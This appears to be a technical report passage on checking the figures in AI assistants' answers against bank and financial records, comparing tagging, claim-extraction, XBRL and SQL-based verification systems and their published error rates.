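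Comparing values doesn't help when the model takes both the number and the tag from the same wrong record. This seems to be a common mistake even among current models. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three of them 540 questions about American company filings, and scored separately whether each figure matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra matched the source about 99% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 95%. But 6.2% of Claude's figures, 5.3% of GPT-6's and 14.9% of DeepSeek's matched the source and still belonged to another company, measure, period or unit, so a comparison of values would have passed them.

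In one case, GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, a number that appears in a filing but covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. In another case, DeepSeek gave a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report as the year-end figure.

Zhu and colleagues did not test Proof-Carrying Numbers, so these rates don't show how often it would fail. Their value check deliberately ignored errors of scale, such as thousands for millions, many of which Solatorio's verifier would catch because it converts units first. Their error counts also included correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which the protocol does not cover. Most of the errors came from questions about investment holdings, where the rate was 17–34%. On ordinary company accounts it was 0.7% for GPT-6, 1.8% for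 Claude and 5.4% for DeepSeek. A question about one customer's current account is probably closer in difficulty to the questions about company accounts, but a customer with a joint account and two savings accounts who asks for a total could get an error like the one with the 256 shares.

### Numbers without tags

The protocol's other large gap is that the verifier checks only what the model tags. If the model writes "Your available balance is $1,294.17" with no tag, the customer sees the wrong balance without a warning. The number correctly carries no badge, but the customer has to notice that the badge is missing.

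It is not known how often models leave figures untagged. Solatorio writes that models tag numbers with "reasonable recall" after prompting or light training, but gives no rate. In the blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, the World Bank acknowledges that models may not follow the format. It also states that the protocol checks every value the model generates, which is not true of the design in Solatorio's paper. A bank could quite easily measure the rate itself by checking what share of the figures in a sample of answers have tags.

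Derived figures will often be bare too, because the paper leaves ratios and totals to future work. The assistant can't cite a record for "15% less" unless the bank's software calculates the percentage beforehand and gives the result its own identifier.

The World Bank has continued to develop the protocol. It is an optional feature of the Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, a free program that other organisations can connect to their own databases. It is also optional in the version the Bank configures for its own development statistics. The repository contains packages for two programming languages, ready-made badges and a sample chat application. The Bank's project website also suggests using the protocol for financial reporting, medical statistics and legal documents. None of these sources includes the share of numbers that models tag, or how often a verified number is wrong for its sentence. There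 is therefore good evidence that people can build and run such a system, but almost no evidence about how well it works.

### Free-text checking

A free-text check starts from the words the customer will read, regardless of which record the model used, so it is the only one of the three designs that can catch a correct figure in the wrong sentence. Given "You spent $718.00 in February", it should look up February's spending, find $612.40 and reject the $718.00. It also covers every number in the answer, whether or not the model followed instructions.

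The hard part is working out what each figure refers to. A simpler check skips this step and accepts any number that appears somewhere in the customer's records. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a check accepts wrong numbers, using scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these.

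They then built a program that scores how well the words around a number identify a particular result, and compares that with how well they fit similar values nearby. It certified 85 numbers, and human reviewers could trace 78 of them (92%). But it certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, and reviewers could also trace most of the uncertified ones they sampled, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. At those rates, a bank that withheld every uncertified figure would withhold more correct figures than wrong ones.

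Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to a language model. The model recognised more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Their setting was unusually hard, with thousands of machine-written results and many repeated values. A bank customer has perhaps a few dozen relevant records with clear names, so a free-text check should be able to confirm a much larger share of the correct figures.

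### Matching the design to the job

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of controlling statistical reports in *Provenance Before Prose*, but did not test tags. In one experiment, two models wrote up clinical trials in which a measurement had significantly risen or fallen, and reviewers checked whether the reports stated the right direction. The times come from a separate task, in which DeepSeek wrote longer reports on brain scans.

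| Method | Reports with the direction reversed | Median time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 14 of 117 | 112 seconds |
| Free text, then a second pass by the model to check it | 11 of 109 | 295 seconds |
| Template whose slots the model fills | 17 of 119 | 124 seconds |
| Statements that software fixes in advance | 0 of 116 | 77 seconds |

The differences among the top three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The template method constrained the model less than SymGen did, because the model chose the values for the slots. About 2.5% of its outputs contained a harmful invented result, compared with 5.9% for free text. In the last method, software set each statement's source, numbers, direction and strength, and the model then wrote only the connecting prose. The zero for this method is partly built in, because the software received the correct direction at the start. A bank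 is in the same position, though, because it knows which of its fields is the available balance.

For fixed account messages, such as a balance, a due date or a payment confirmation, this strict kind of placeholder is the best choice. The software should supply the whole sentence "Your available balance is $1,249.17", not just the amount, so that the right number can't follow the wrong words. The model can still misjudge whether the customer is asking about a balance or a payment, but the sentence it releases will be true.

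Tags suit data assistants, where people ask for comparisons across thousands of statistics and nobody can write the phrases in advance. The model can round and rephrase naturally, and the users are often analysts who will understand a badge and open the source behind it. The verifier does not compare the words with the record, so it is useful to add a free-text check of the measure and the date. This check is easier than usual because the tag already narrows the search to one record.

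Free-text checking alone suits open-ended prose and systems that the bank cannot change. If an outside company supplies the assistant and the bank receives only finished answers, the bank cannot prompt the model for placeholders or tags. The check should then leave the text unchanged. In Fan and colleagues' brain-scan task, the second pass both checked and rewrote the report, and their measure of numbers with no match in the evidence rose from 0.55 to 0.90.

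## Reading the figures in an answer and finding the matching record

A free-text check starts with a sentence and has to end with two values that a program can compare. Suppose the bank's assistant writes on 1 March: "You have about $1.2k to spend, and your $84.50 payment is due in two days." The sentence contains three numeric claims, and software can process each one in four steps:

1. Find the figure, even if it has no digits.
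2. Work out what it measures, for whom or what, in which unit and at what time.
3. Convert it to a standard form.
4. Fetch the one record that fits the description from step 2.

| | "about $1.2k" | "$84.50" | "in two days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Available balance | Amount of the next payment | Due date of the next payment |
| For whom or what | This customer's account | This customer's account | This customer's account |
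| Unit | US dollars | US dollars | Calendar date |
| Time | Now | Next payment | Counted from 1 March |
| Standard form | About 1200.00 | 84.50 | 3 March |
| Reference value | 1249.17 | 84.50 | 3 March |

Finding the figures is the easiest part. Software more often goes wrong over what a figure describes, and then it fetches the wrong record.

### Figures that a search for digits misses

The simplest extractor is a pattern search. A programmer writes a pattern such as "a dollar sign followed by digits", and the software returns all text that matches. This is fast, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but language models often write figures in ways the pattern doesn't match.

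| Wording | What a search for digits returns | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| "twelve hundred dollars" | Nothing | 1200.00 US dollars |
| "$1.2k" | 1.2 | 1200.00 US dollars |
| "a dozen payments" | Nothing | 12 payments |
| "half of January's spending" | Nothing | 0.5 × 718.00 = 359.00 US dollars |
| "your spending doubled" | Nothing | New amount ÷ old amount = 2, a rise of 100% |
| "no fee" | Nothing | Fee of 0.00 US dollars |
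| "between $80 and $90" | 80 and 90, as separate figures | One range from 80.00 to 90.00 US dollars |
| "due tomorrow" | Nothing | A calendar date |

Programmers can add patterns for "k", "dozen" and number words. "Half" and "doubled" are harder because the software must also identify which figure is being halved or doubled, and then do the calculation. "No fee" is a claim that the fee is zero, so it passes only if the fee field holds 0.00. If the field is blank, the claim is unverifiable, because a blank may mean only that nobody entered the fee.

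Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues (2023), in *CQE*, compared several tools for extracting quantities on 590 sentences from news articles. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of real items the tool found. Quantulum3, a popular pattern-based tool, scored 73.0% for finding numbers but only 47.2% for finding a number together with its unit. It gave the unit in "0.1 percent at 5884" as "percent per ampere-turn". The team's own program, CQE, uses 61 rules about grammar and scored 92.0% and 85.6% on the same tasks. It can also ignore numbers that are not quantities, such as the 500 in "S&P 500", and assign dollars to both figures in "8 or $9".

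CQE did much worse at identifying what each number was about. It scored 76.1% when any overlap with the right words counted and 57.0% when the words had to match exactly. This is hard for people too, since the two annotators agreed perfectly on the values but less well on what the values described.

Newer methods also find figures more reliably than they identify what the figures describe. *Automated Extraction of Techno-Economic Data from 76,000 Energy System Studies* (2026) uses Quinex, a library built on two small fine-tuned language models. Quinex scored over 98% for finding quantities, 87% for linking them to the right property and 82% for linking them to the right entity. Those scores come from technical text. A bank with a few dozen fields should do better, but it should still expect more errors in linking "$1,249.17" to "balance" than in finding the figure.

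Mistakes in an extractor can also look like mistakes in the model. Zhu and colleagues used a pattern-based extractor to audit the financial answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models. They reviewed a sample of 224 apparent failures by Claude and found that 172 came from faults in their own scoring software, such as misreading descriptions of time periods. After they fixed the software, the share of Claude's figures that referred to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. In a live check, each of those faults would have caused a false alarm, in which the check rejects a correct figure.

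### Converting units, percentages and dates

A symbol can stand for several units. "¥" may mean Japanese yen or Chinese yuan, "p" may mean pence or points, and "pounds" may be money or weight. Almasian and colleagues found 18 such symbols and abbreviations in their dictionary of units and trained a small model for each to choose a meaning from the surrounding words. A bank can usually avoid the problem by reading a bare "$" in the currency of the account. If the answer gives a different currency, such as "£84.50" for a dollar payment, the check should reject the figure rather than convert it, because conversion would require an exchange rate, which changes by the minute.

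Number formats differ too. In German text, "1.249" is one thousand two hundred and forty-nine, while in American text it is just under one and a quarter. The software should follow the language setting of the conversation.

Misreading a figure's scale causes larger errors. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, Claude misread a column of dollar amounts as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". Sometimes the unit changes within the database. Form 13F, on which American investment managers report their holdings, gives values in thousands of dollars for filings before 3 January 2023 and in dollars for filings from that date on. Each field's definition should therefore state its unit and the dates for which that unit applies.

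The extractor should record "percent" and "percentage points" as different units. If a savings rate goes from 4% to 5%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 25%. If the rate starts at 4%, "your rate rose by 1%" could mean a new rate of 5% or of 4.04%. The extractor should treat a change in a rate as ambiguous if the wording doesn't make clear which is meant. It should also record the direction of a change, because "you spent 15% less" and "you spent 15% more" contain the same number. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, 20 of 350 changes with correct digits had the wrong direction.

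Dates written in digits are often ambiguous. "03/04" is 4 March in the United States and 3 April in most other countries. Of the 365 dates in a year, 132 are ambiguous because the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. The software should use the customer's regional settings to determine the order of day and month. It must not try both orders and keep whichever one matches the database, because a wrong date would then be more likely to pass.

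"Today", "tomorrow" and "in two days" depend on the time zone. At 5 p.m. on 1 March in California, it is already 1 a.m. on 2 March in UTC, the standard time that many servers use. Suppose the payment is due on 3 March and the assistant writes "due tomorrow". This is wrong, because tomorrow is 2 March for the customer. But a check that counts from the server's date would get 3 March and pass the answer. It would also reject the correct answer, "in two days". The software should count from the date where the customer is, and the assistant could avoid the problem by writing "3 March".

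### What a language-model extractor adds and costs

A language model can extract figures from sentences that no reasonable set of patterns covers. For example, it can extract a second payment of $84.50 from "Your $84.50 payment is due on 3 March, and the same again goes out on the 10th". It can also use the customer's question to match an amount to an account. If the customer asked about savings and the assistant replied "You have $3,000", the model can match the $3,000 to the savings account.

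But a language model can also skip a figure, change its digits or invent one. Combining the model with a pattern search reduces this risk. The prompt in *MeasHalu* (2026), which deals with measurements in scientific text, includes the quantities that Quantulum found and a warning that they may be wrong. A bank could add ordinary code to check that the words behind each extracted claim appear in the answer and that every number the pattern search found belongs to a claim. The code would mark any leftover number as unverified.

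In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) check financial claims by having a language model quote the passage behind each number. Ordinary code discards any quote that does not appear in the source or does not contain the number. They note that this stops the model from inventing support, but a genuine quote can still come with the wrong period or unit.

The main drawbacks are delay and expense. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, took 6.1 seconds to check one financial claim. A much smaller model trained to imitate it checked 95% of claims within 0.34 seconds each. It also cut the cost per question from $0.047 to $0.003, or from $470 to $30 a day at 10,000 answers a day. Prices and speeds have changed since, but a customer waiting for a balance will notice a delay of several seconds.

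The language model should only extract the claim and leave the comparison to code. The small model in FinGround also judged whether claims were true, and it caught only 71.4% of false claims whose value was within 5% of the correct figure. The miscopied balance of $1,294.17 is 3.6% away from $1,249.17, so it falls in the range where that model did worst. A program that compares the two numbers will always detect the difference. Many of FinGround's false alarms involved words such as "approximately". The extractor should therefore store such words separately from the number, so a later step can decide how much rounding to allow.

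### Claimify and self-contained claims

Extracting figures is a special case of a problem that fact-checkers have studied for longer: how to turn a passage into statements that someone could check one at a time. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft research system that uses a language model for this. It works in four stages:

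1. It splits an answer into sentences and keeps the surrounding text for context.
2. It removes opinions and other content that nobody could verify.
3. It looks for ambiguity, and drops the sentence if the question and context do not resolve it.
4. It rewrites what remains as separate claims that make sense on their own.

In its unusual third stage, Claimify treats an ambiguity as resolved only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. "They will update the policy next year" remains ambiguous if the context doesn't show who "they" are. Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. "You have $1,249.17 in your current and savings accounts" could mean the total or the amount in each.

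Claimify puts inferred details in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." A bank's extractor could do the same and return "[This customer's available] balance is $1,249.17." Anyone investigating a disputed result could then see which words the extractor added to the assistant's answer.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and three similar systems on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. All four used GPT-4o.

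| System | Claims that follow from the original text | Verifiable details captured | Captured details that were verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% |

Claimify had the best balance. It also correctly judged whether a sentence contained a factual claim 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the next best system tested on that task. GPT-4o did most of the scoring in the table, but Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of its decisions about which details the claims had captured.

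The 87.6% matters most for a check before release, because it means Claimify missed about one verifiable detail in eight. The study doesn't report how many of those were figures. Claimify also drops a whole sentence when one part is ambiguous. If the bank's assistant wrote "Your balance is $1,249.17 and your $84.50 payment is due on 3 March", and the word "balance" was ambiguous, Claimify would drop the payment too. That is acceptable in research, but a bank has to treat every figure in a dropped sentence as unverified so that none is released unchecked.

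Missing context was another weakness. When the researchers restored context that the claims had left out, the verdict from a web search changed for about 11.5% of Claimify's claims, the lowest rate of the four systems.

A claim can make sense on its own and still lack the details needed to find its database record. In an example from Microsoft's blog post about the Claimify system, the original text gave Argentina's monthly inflation as "as high as 25.5%" and described a forecast that annual inflation could "double to 300%". Claimify turned both into clear sentences, but neither the text nor the claim named the month with the 25.5% rate, so a program could not determine which record to fetch. "Double to 300%" also implies a current rate of 150%, which appears nowhere in the text. A bank's extractor should therefore fill in a fixed set of fields, like the rows in the table at the start of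 this section, and leave a field empty if the answer does not supply it.

### Choosing one record

A bank's check has an advantage over a general fact-checker because the login identifies the customer. The check should rely on the login for this, never the conversation. If it used an account number from the answer, a correct balance for somebody else's account would pass, and the customer would see it marked as verified. The text can help the check choose among the accounts that the login permits, as when the answer mentions "your savings account", but it must not add accounts to that set.

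Next, the system maps the wording to a defined field. The bank can list the phrases that refer to each field, such as "available balance", "left to spend" and "you can spend" for the available balance. A language model can handle phrases that are not on the list, provided it has to choose an existing field or answer "none" or "more than one", so that the system can't look up a field that doesn't exist.

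"Balance" on its own could mean either the available balance of $1,249.17 or the ledger balance of $1,431.02. The customer's question sometimes settles it.

| The customer asks | The assistant writes | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much can I spend?" | "Your balance is $1,431.02." | Available balance | Fails, because the reference value is $1,249.17 |
| "What is the total of my posted transactions?" | "Your balance is $1,431.02." | Ledger balance | Passes |
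| "What's my balance?" | "Your balance is $1,431.02." | Either | Unverified |

In the last row, the software should not guess which balance the assistant meant. If it chose the ledger balance because that balance equals $1,431.02, it would be using the figure to select the reference value for checking that same figure, and any figure that matched either balance would pass.

The bank can safely reduce the number of unverified answers in two ways. It can define "balance" alone as the available balance and tell the assistant to use the word that way. It can also accept a figure that matches every field the wording could mean. For example, if the bank were holding no money for card purchases, both balances would be the same and the figure would be correct under either meaning.

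Choosing the wrong field can reverse the meaning of an answer. In one case that Guan and colleagues examined, a financial research assistant had to describe how Walmart's American and international operations had performed. The question called for income from continuing operations, but the assistant used the table of total income before tax. It concluded that Walmart's foreign income had fallen 8.9%, when the correct answer was a rise of 65.6%. Of the 190 wrong answers in that collection, 145 mainly involved missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two were errors of arithmetic or sign. The gap is very large, though the counts are approximate because a language model sorted the errors and nobody checked its work.

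### Why an equal number elsewhere in the database proves little

The check needs to compare the figure with the matching record because a large database contains almost every plausible amount. A simpler check that searched the whole database for $1,294.17 would pass the figure if it appeared in any record, even one unrelated to the answer.

There are about 200,000 amounts between $0.00 and $2,000.00. Suppose the bank's database holds *M* amounts spread evenly over that range. The chance that a random wrong amount matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)*ᴹ*. That chance is 0.02% for one customer with 40 amounts on record, 39% for a database of 100,000 amounts, and 99.3% for a database of a million. Real amounts are not spread evenly, since many prices and payments are round numbers, so a wrong figure of $50.00 would be even more likely to match.

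Searching only the customer's own records prevents most chance matches, but the check would still pass a sentence that gives the ledger balance as the amount spent. Small whole numbers are a particular problem because they appear in almost any customer's records, as the 3 in "You have 3 payments due this week" would.

The check should therefore choose the record before it reads the figure. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system for company accounts that mostly works this way. The system identifies the required measure, period and unit, takes the value from the company's official filing, and only then compares it with the model's answer. If it cannot find a suitable record, it gives no verdict.

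### XBRL and FinGPT's validation pipeline

Company accounts are a good test of these methods because their figures already have labels that software can read. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format that labels each figure with its company, measure, period and unit. According to *FinTagging* (2025), it dates from 1999 and 65 countries now use it. The American version has more than 17,000 standard measures, called concepts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to file their financial statements in XBRL and publishes the filings.

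Two figures from ExxonMobil's accounts show how precise the labels are:

| | All debt due within a year | Long-term debt due within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Exxon Mobil Corporation | Exxon Mobil Corporation |
| XBRL concept | `DebtCurrent` | `LongTermDebtAndCapitalLeaseObligationsCurrent` |
| Period | End of fiscal 2024 | End of fiscal 2024 |
| Unit | US dollars | US dollars |
| Value | 4,955 million | 4,892 million |

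When Zhu and colleagues asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, GPT-6 Astra gave $4.89 billion, which left out $63 million in bank loans. The figures with and without the loans differ only in their concept label, so a check that identified the company, date and unit correctly could still fetch the wrong figure.

Other labels also matter. *FinReporting* (2026), a system that converts accounts between countries' formats, has to distinguish figures for a whole group from those for the parent company alone, and a balance on one day from a total over a quarter or a year. The labels can also be wrong. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) notes a high error rate in XBRL filings, and a check that relies on a mislabelled figure will repeat the error.

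FinGPT, an open-source project that adapts language models to finance, has published a complete design for checking answers against XBRL filings. It is part of the project's research assistant, Agentic FinSearch. As Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* explains, the check has three stages:

1. Tagging turns a sentence such as "Apple's Q3 2024 gross profit was $28.3 billion" into six fields: company, concept, period, unit, context (such as a business segment) and value. The software finds likely concepts in the official American list and selects one, so it cannot make up a concept.
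2. Retrieval looks up the value in the company's SEC filing and returns it with the filing's reference number and date.
3. Matching compares the two values. The user sees "Verified" if they agree within a small tolerance and "Mismatch" if they do not. "Skipped" means that the software could not find a usable figure, and "Not Applicable" means that the measure does not exist for that company. Many banks, for example, do not separate current assets from other assets, so they have no ratio of current assets to current liabilities.

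The working version covers much less than the design. It holds one annual filing each for Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, all from fiscal 2023, so the sentence about Apple's third quarter of 2024 would get "Skipped". It also supports only three checks: gross margin, the ratio of current assets to current liabilities, and whether a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity. For Tesla, the last check has to include a separate category of equity that investors can redeem. Leaving it out makes the two sides differ by 0.2% even though the accounts are correct.

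The working version also avoids the hardest part of reading free text. The assistant reports its own claims to the checking software as it writes, and when the user clicks a button, the software checks only those claims. It misses any figure the assistant doesn't report, and the World Bank's tags leave the same gap. A bank that wants to check figures before release would have to run the software automatically and add an extractor for unreported figures.

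Agentic FinSearch publishes no accuracy figure. Its target is to give a verdict on at least 80% of the claims in a 24-question test, but any verdict counts, so reaching the target would not show that the verdicts were right.

VeriFin and FinVerify give a better idea of how well this approach can work. Both used a set of 600 questions about company accounts, most of which required adding or subtracting several filed figures. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers from any of the six models that Hall and colleagues tested. It accepted 304 correct answers from Qwen3-30B, an open model, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

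VeriFin rejected some correct answers, including 37 of the 597 that GPT-5.5 got right. Some of these false alarms occurred because it fetched the wrong record. In one, it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with the filing for 2026. In another, it confused the value of a company's property and equipment after depreciation with the value before depreciation. On 67 more varied questions about company filings, it gave no verdict on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers.

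FinVerify reached a verdict on 596 of the 600 questions. It accepted one wrong answer and, judging by its overall accuracy of 97.0%, rejected about 17 correct ones. But 23% of the answers FinVerify accepted were wrong on Agent Finance Reasoning, a collection of longer research tasks in which the assistant chose its own sources and calculations. A question about one customer's balance is closer to the 600 questions, but an assistant that also compares accounts, explains trends or gives financial advice will produce claims more like those in the research tasks.

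## Checking totals, averages and rankings with generated queries

The bank's database holds every purchase the customer made in January and February, but no field contains "15% less than in January". The bank could calculate and store that percentage every month, but customers might also ask about groceries, the last three weeks or their average restaurant bill. The bank can't store every figure that might be derived from these purchases, so the software usually has to calculate the reference value when it checks a figure.

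Most business databases accept requests in SQL (Structured Query Language), a standard language for selecting, adding up and sorting records. For the claim about January, the software could run this query:

```sql
SELECT month, SUM(amount)
FROM purchases
WHERE account = 'current-01'
  AND month IN ('2026-01', '2026-02')
GROUP BY month;
```

The query adds up the customer's purchases for each of the two months and returns $718.00 and $612.40. Ordinary code then divides the $105.60 difference by January's total. The result is 14.7%, which rounds to the claimed 15%.

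A language model can write the query from the assistant's sentence, but the query can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong thing. The table shows the results of checking the correct claim of "15% less" with four different calculations. The row with a transfer assumes that the customer also moved $300 to a savings account in February.

| Calculation | Result | "15% less" |
|---|---|---|
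| Difference divided by January's spending | 14.7% less | Passes |
| Difference divided by February's spending | 17.2% less | Fails |
| Change from January, with the $300 transfer counted as spending | 27.1% more | Fails |
| Change from January, with both totals first rounded to the nearest $100 | 14.3% less | Fails |

The check should calculate from unrounded amounts and round only the result. Rounding the totals to $700 and $600 changes each by less than 3%, but it reduces the difference between them from $105.60 to $100.00, which is enough to change the percentage from 15% to 14%.

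A wrong answer can also pass the check if the query is wrong. If the assistant wrongly divides by February's spending and writes "17% less", a query with the same mistake will confirm it. This is a real risk when language models write both the answer and the query.

### How CEDAR writes its queries

Jayasekara and Trummer (2025), in *CEDAR*, describe a system that checks articles against the data behind them. They compare it to a spell checker because it marks possible mistakes for an author to review.

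CEDAR replaces the claimed figure with "x" before asking a model for a query that would find x, so that the model can't copy the figure into the query. One article in the tests mentioned two fatal accidents involving Malaysia Airlines. When the model could see the number, it wrote a query that output a fixed 2 if the airline's record also contained 2. Such a query can return only 2 or nothing, so it could not show that the true number was 3. With the figure hidden, the model wrote a query that looked up the airline's number of fatal accidents.

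The system then works through a series of attempts:

1. A cheap model receives the sentence, the paragraph around it and a description of the table, and writes one query.
2. CEDAR runs the query and compares the result with the claimed figure. If the two have the same order of magnitude, it accepts the query as plausible. It then marks the claim correct if the result rounds to the claimed figure, and incorrect if not.
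3. If the result is far off, CEDAR tries again or moves to a more expensive model.
4. The most expensive attempts use an agent, a model that can work in several steps. It can list the values in a column and test its own queries. In one example, an agent searched for wine consumption in the "United States", found nothing, listed the countries and discovered that the table used "USA".

Once CEDAR has a plausible query for one claim in an article, it gives the model that query as an example for the remaining claims. CEDAR withholds the claimed figure from the agent. When the agent tests a query, CEDAR returns the result and indicates whether it is close to, above or below the claimed figure.

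The plausibility test relies on earlier research, which found that wrong figures in texts are usually near the right ones. If an article gives 2 accidents and the query returns 40,000, the query is probably wrong. This assumption is reasonable for newspaper articles but weaker for language models, which also make errors of scale. If the assistant writes that an $84.50 payment is $8,450, a correct query returns $84.50, but CEDAR would treat that result as implausible and keep trying. If a later query returned an unrelated amount in the thousands, CEDAR would select that one instead. The test also doesn't help with small mistakes, such as confusing 14.7% with 17.2%, because both figures have the same order of magnitude.

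Each new query also makes it more likely that one will match the claimed figure by chance. A bank can treat a large gap as a reason to have someone look at the query, but it should not keep generating queries until one returns the assistant's figure.

### The saving from cheap attempts

CEDAR pays for an expensive attempt only if all the cheaper ones fail. Let *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ be the costs of three methods, in the order CEDAR tries them, and let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the chances that the first two succeed. The expected cost of checking a claim is then

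*C*₁ + (1 − *A*₁) × *C*₂ + (1 − *A*₁) × (1 − *A*₂) × *C*₃

and the pattern continues for longer series.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.001 per claim and succeeds 70% of the time, while an agent costs $0.05 and succeeds 90% of the time. Trying the cheap model first costs $0.001 + 0.3 × $0.05 = $0.016 on average. Trying the agent first costs $0.05 + 0.1 × $0.001 = $0.0501, about three times as much. In either order, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 97%.

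The formula assumes that the methods fail independently, which Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge is a simplification. Models often fail on the same sentences, so the 97% is probably too high. A cheaper method can also produce a query that is wrong but plausible, in which case CEDAR stops there and never tries the better method.

### CEDAR's results

The main test used 392 numerical claims from 56 texts, including articles from the New York Times and the news site FiveThirtyEight. The claims came from a 2019 project by Jo, Trummer and colleagues, whose AggChecker system also translated claims into queries, searching a range of fairly simple ones such as counts, averages and percentages.

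In the table, precision is the share of flagged claims that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the system flagged. The last row shows GPT-3.5 with two standard prompts for turning questions into SQL.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 59.7% | 89.6% |
| AggChecker | 36.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with standard prompts | 15% | 64% and 70% |

The paper does not give the counts behind these percentages, but the smallest number of wrong claims that fits them is 48 of the 392. In that case, CEDAR would have caught 43 of the wrong claims and flagged 29 correct ones, while AggChecker would have caught 34 and flagged 60. Some of CEDAR's advantage probably comes from using stronger models, such as GPT-4o, rather than from its design.

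By those counts, CEDAR flagged about one in twelve correct claims. An author can dismiss a false alarm after quickly checking the data, but a bank that blocked every flagged figure would withhold many correct answers.

Checking all 392 claims cost $18.12, or just under five cents each. When Jayasekara and Trummer spread some of the same data over several tables, the cost of checking that group of claims rose from $1.20 to $3.70, though CEDAR's verdicts were as accurate as before. This increase matters for a bank because its data usually sits in many tables.

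The CEDAR paper also reports a test on 20 claims from Wikipedia whose units sometimes differed from those in the data. CEDAR's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.7% when the units matched and 88.9% when it had to convert them. The score did not change for most of the articles, and 20 claims are too few for a reliable estimate.

If none of CEDAR's methods produces a query that runs, CEDAR marks the claim correct, on the assumption that the data cannot settle it. This rule makes sense for authors, who would soon ignore a tool that flagged every claim it could not check, but it would be dangerous in a check before release. In a bank, "Your overdraft limit is $500" could pass precisely because the database has no overdraft limit. A release check has to fail closed, treating the figure as unverified.

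### Thucy and the meaning of "downtown"

Researchers often test such systems on TabFact, a collection of about 118,000 statements on 16,000 Wikipedia tables, each labeled as supported or refuted by its table. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2026) reports 94.3% accuracy on a TabFact test set of about 2,000 statements, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system it lists.

Thucy divides the work among four models. One surveys the available databases, another answers questions about their structure, and a third writes and runs queries. The fourth, the lead model, plans the investigation and gives the verdict. The improvement over earlier systems is not all due to this division of work, because Thucy's lead model was GPT-5 and the earlier systems used older models. Accuracy was still 93.7% with GPT-5 as the lead and GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, in the other three roles.

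Thucy also returns the SQL behind each verdict. In a 2024 report, Seattle's city attorney said that property crime and violent crime had fallen. Thucy counted the incidents in the police department's public data and found small increases, from 40,951 to 41,220 for property crime and from 5,435 to 5,477 for violent crime. Theologitis and Suciu ran the query themselves and confirmed the numbers.

Theologitis and Suciu then tested Thucy on a news report that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen 36% between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Thucy searched three neighbourhoods as "downtown", then tried adding a fourth, but found no fall close to 36% and returned the verdict "Inaccurate". They found that the neighbourhood field was blank for about half of the records, and traced the report to its source, which had given the figure for the police department's M sector. When the claim referred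 to the M sector instead, Thucy counted a fall from 105 incidents to 67, or 36.2%, and changed its verdict to "Verified".

Thucy did the arithmetic correctly both times, but it had to assume a definition of "downtown". A bank has the same problem with "spending", which could include transfers, cash withdrawals or refunds. A model that writes a new query for every answer may also use a different definition each time.

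The method is slow and fairly expensive for a customer service assistant. Thucy cost about five cents per TabFact statement. A messy real claim cost about 20 cents and took a few minutes to check.

### ClaimDB and missing evidence

TabFact is a limited guide to how a check would perform in a bank, because a model can read each of its tables in full and every statement is either supported or refuted. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 53,368 claims about 80 databases. The databases behind the claims average 11 tables and 4.6 million records, far too much for a model to read, so it has to write queries.

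The team started from BIRD, an existing collection of questions with SQL queries written by experts. They kept the questions whose queries had to sort records, calculate totals or averages, or combine at least three tables. GPT-5 turned the answers into true and false claims. It also wrote claims that the database could not settle. For example, it claimed that crimes in Chicago's Central district disproportionately involve tourists, but the database does not record who the victims were. A panel of three models from other companies then checked the claims, and the team discarded about 14% of them.

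The team tested 30 models from 2024 and 2025 on about 1,000 of the claims, split equally between true, false and undecidable. Each model could send up to 20 requests to the database per claim. More than half scored below 55%, and the best, GPT-5-mini, scored 82.7%.

| GPT-5-mini's verdict | How often the verdict was right | Share of such claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| True | 87.5% | 75.4% |
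| Contradicted | 71.3% | 95.2% |
| Not enough information | 96.3% | 77.7% |

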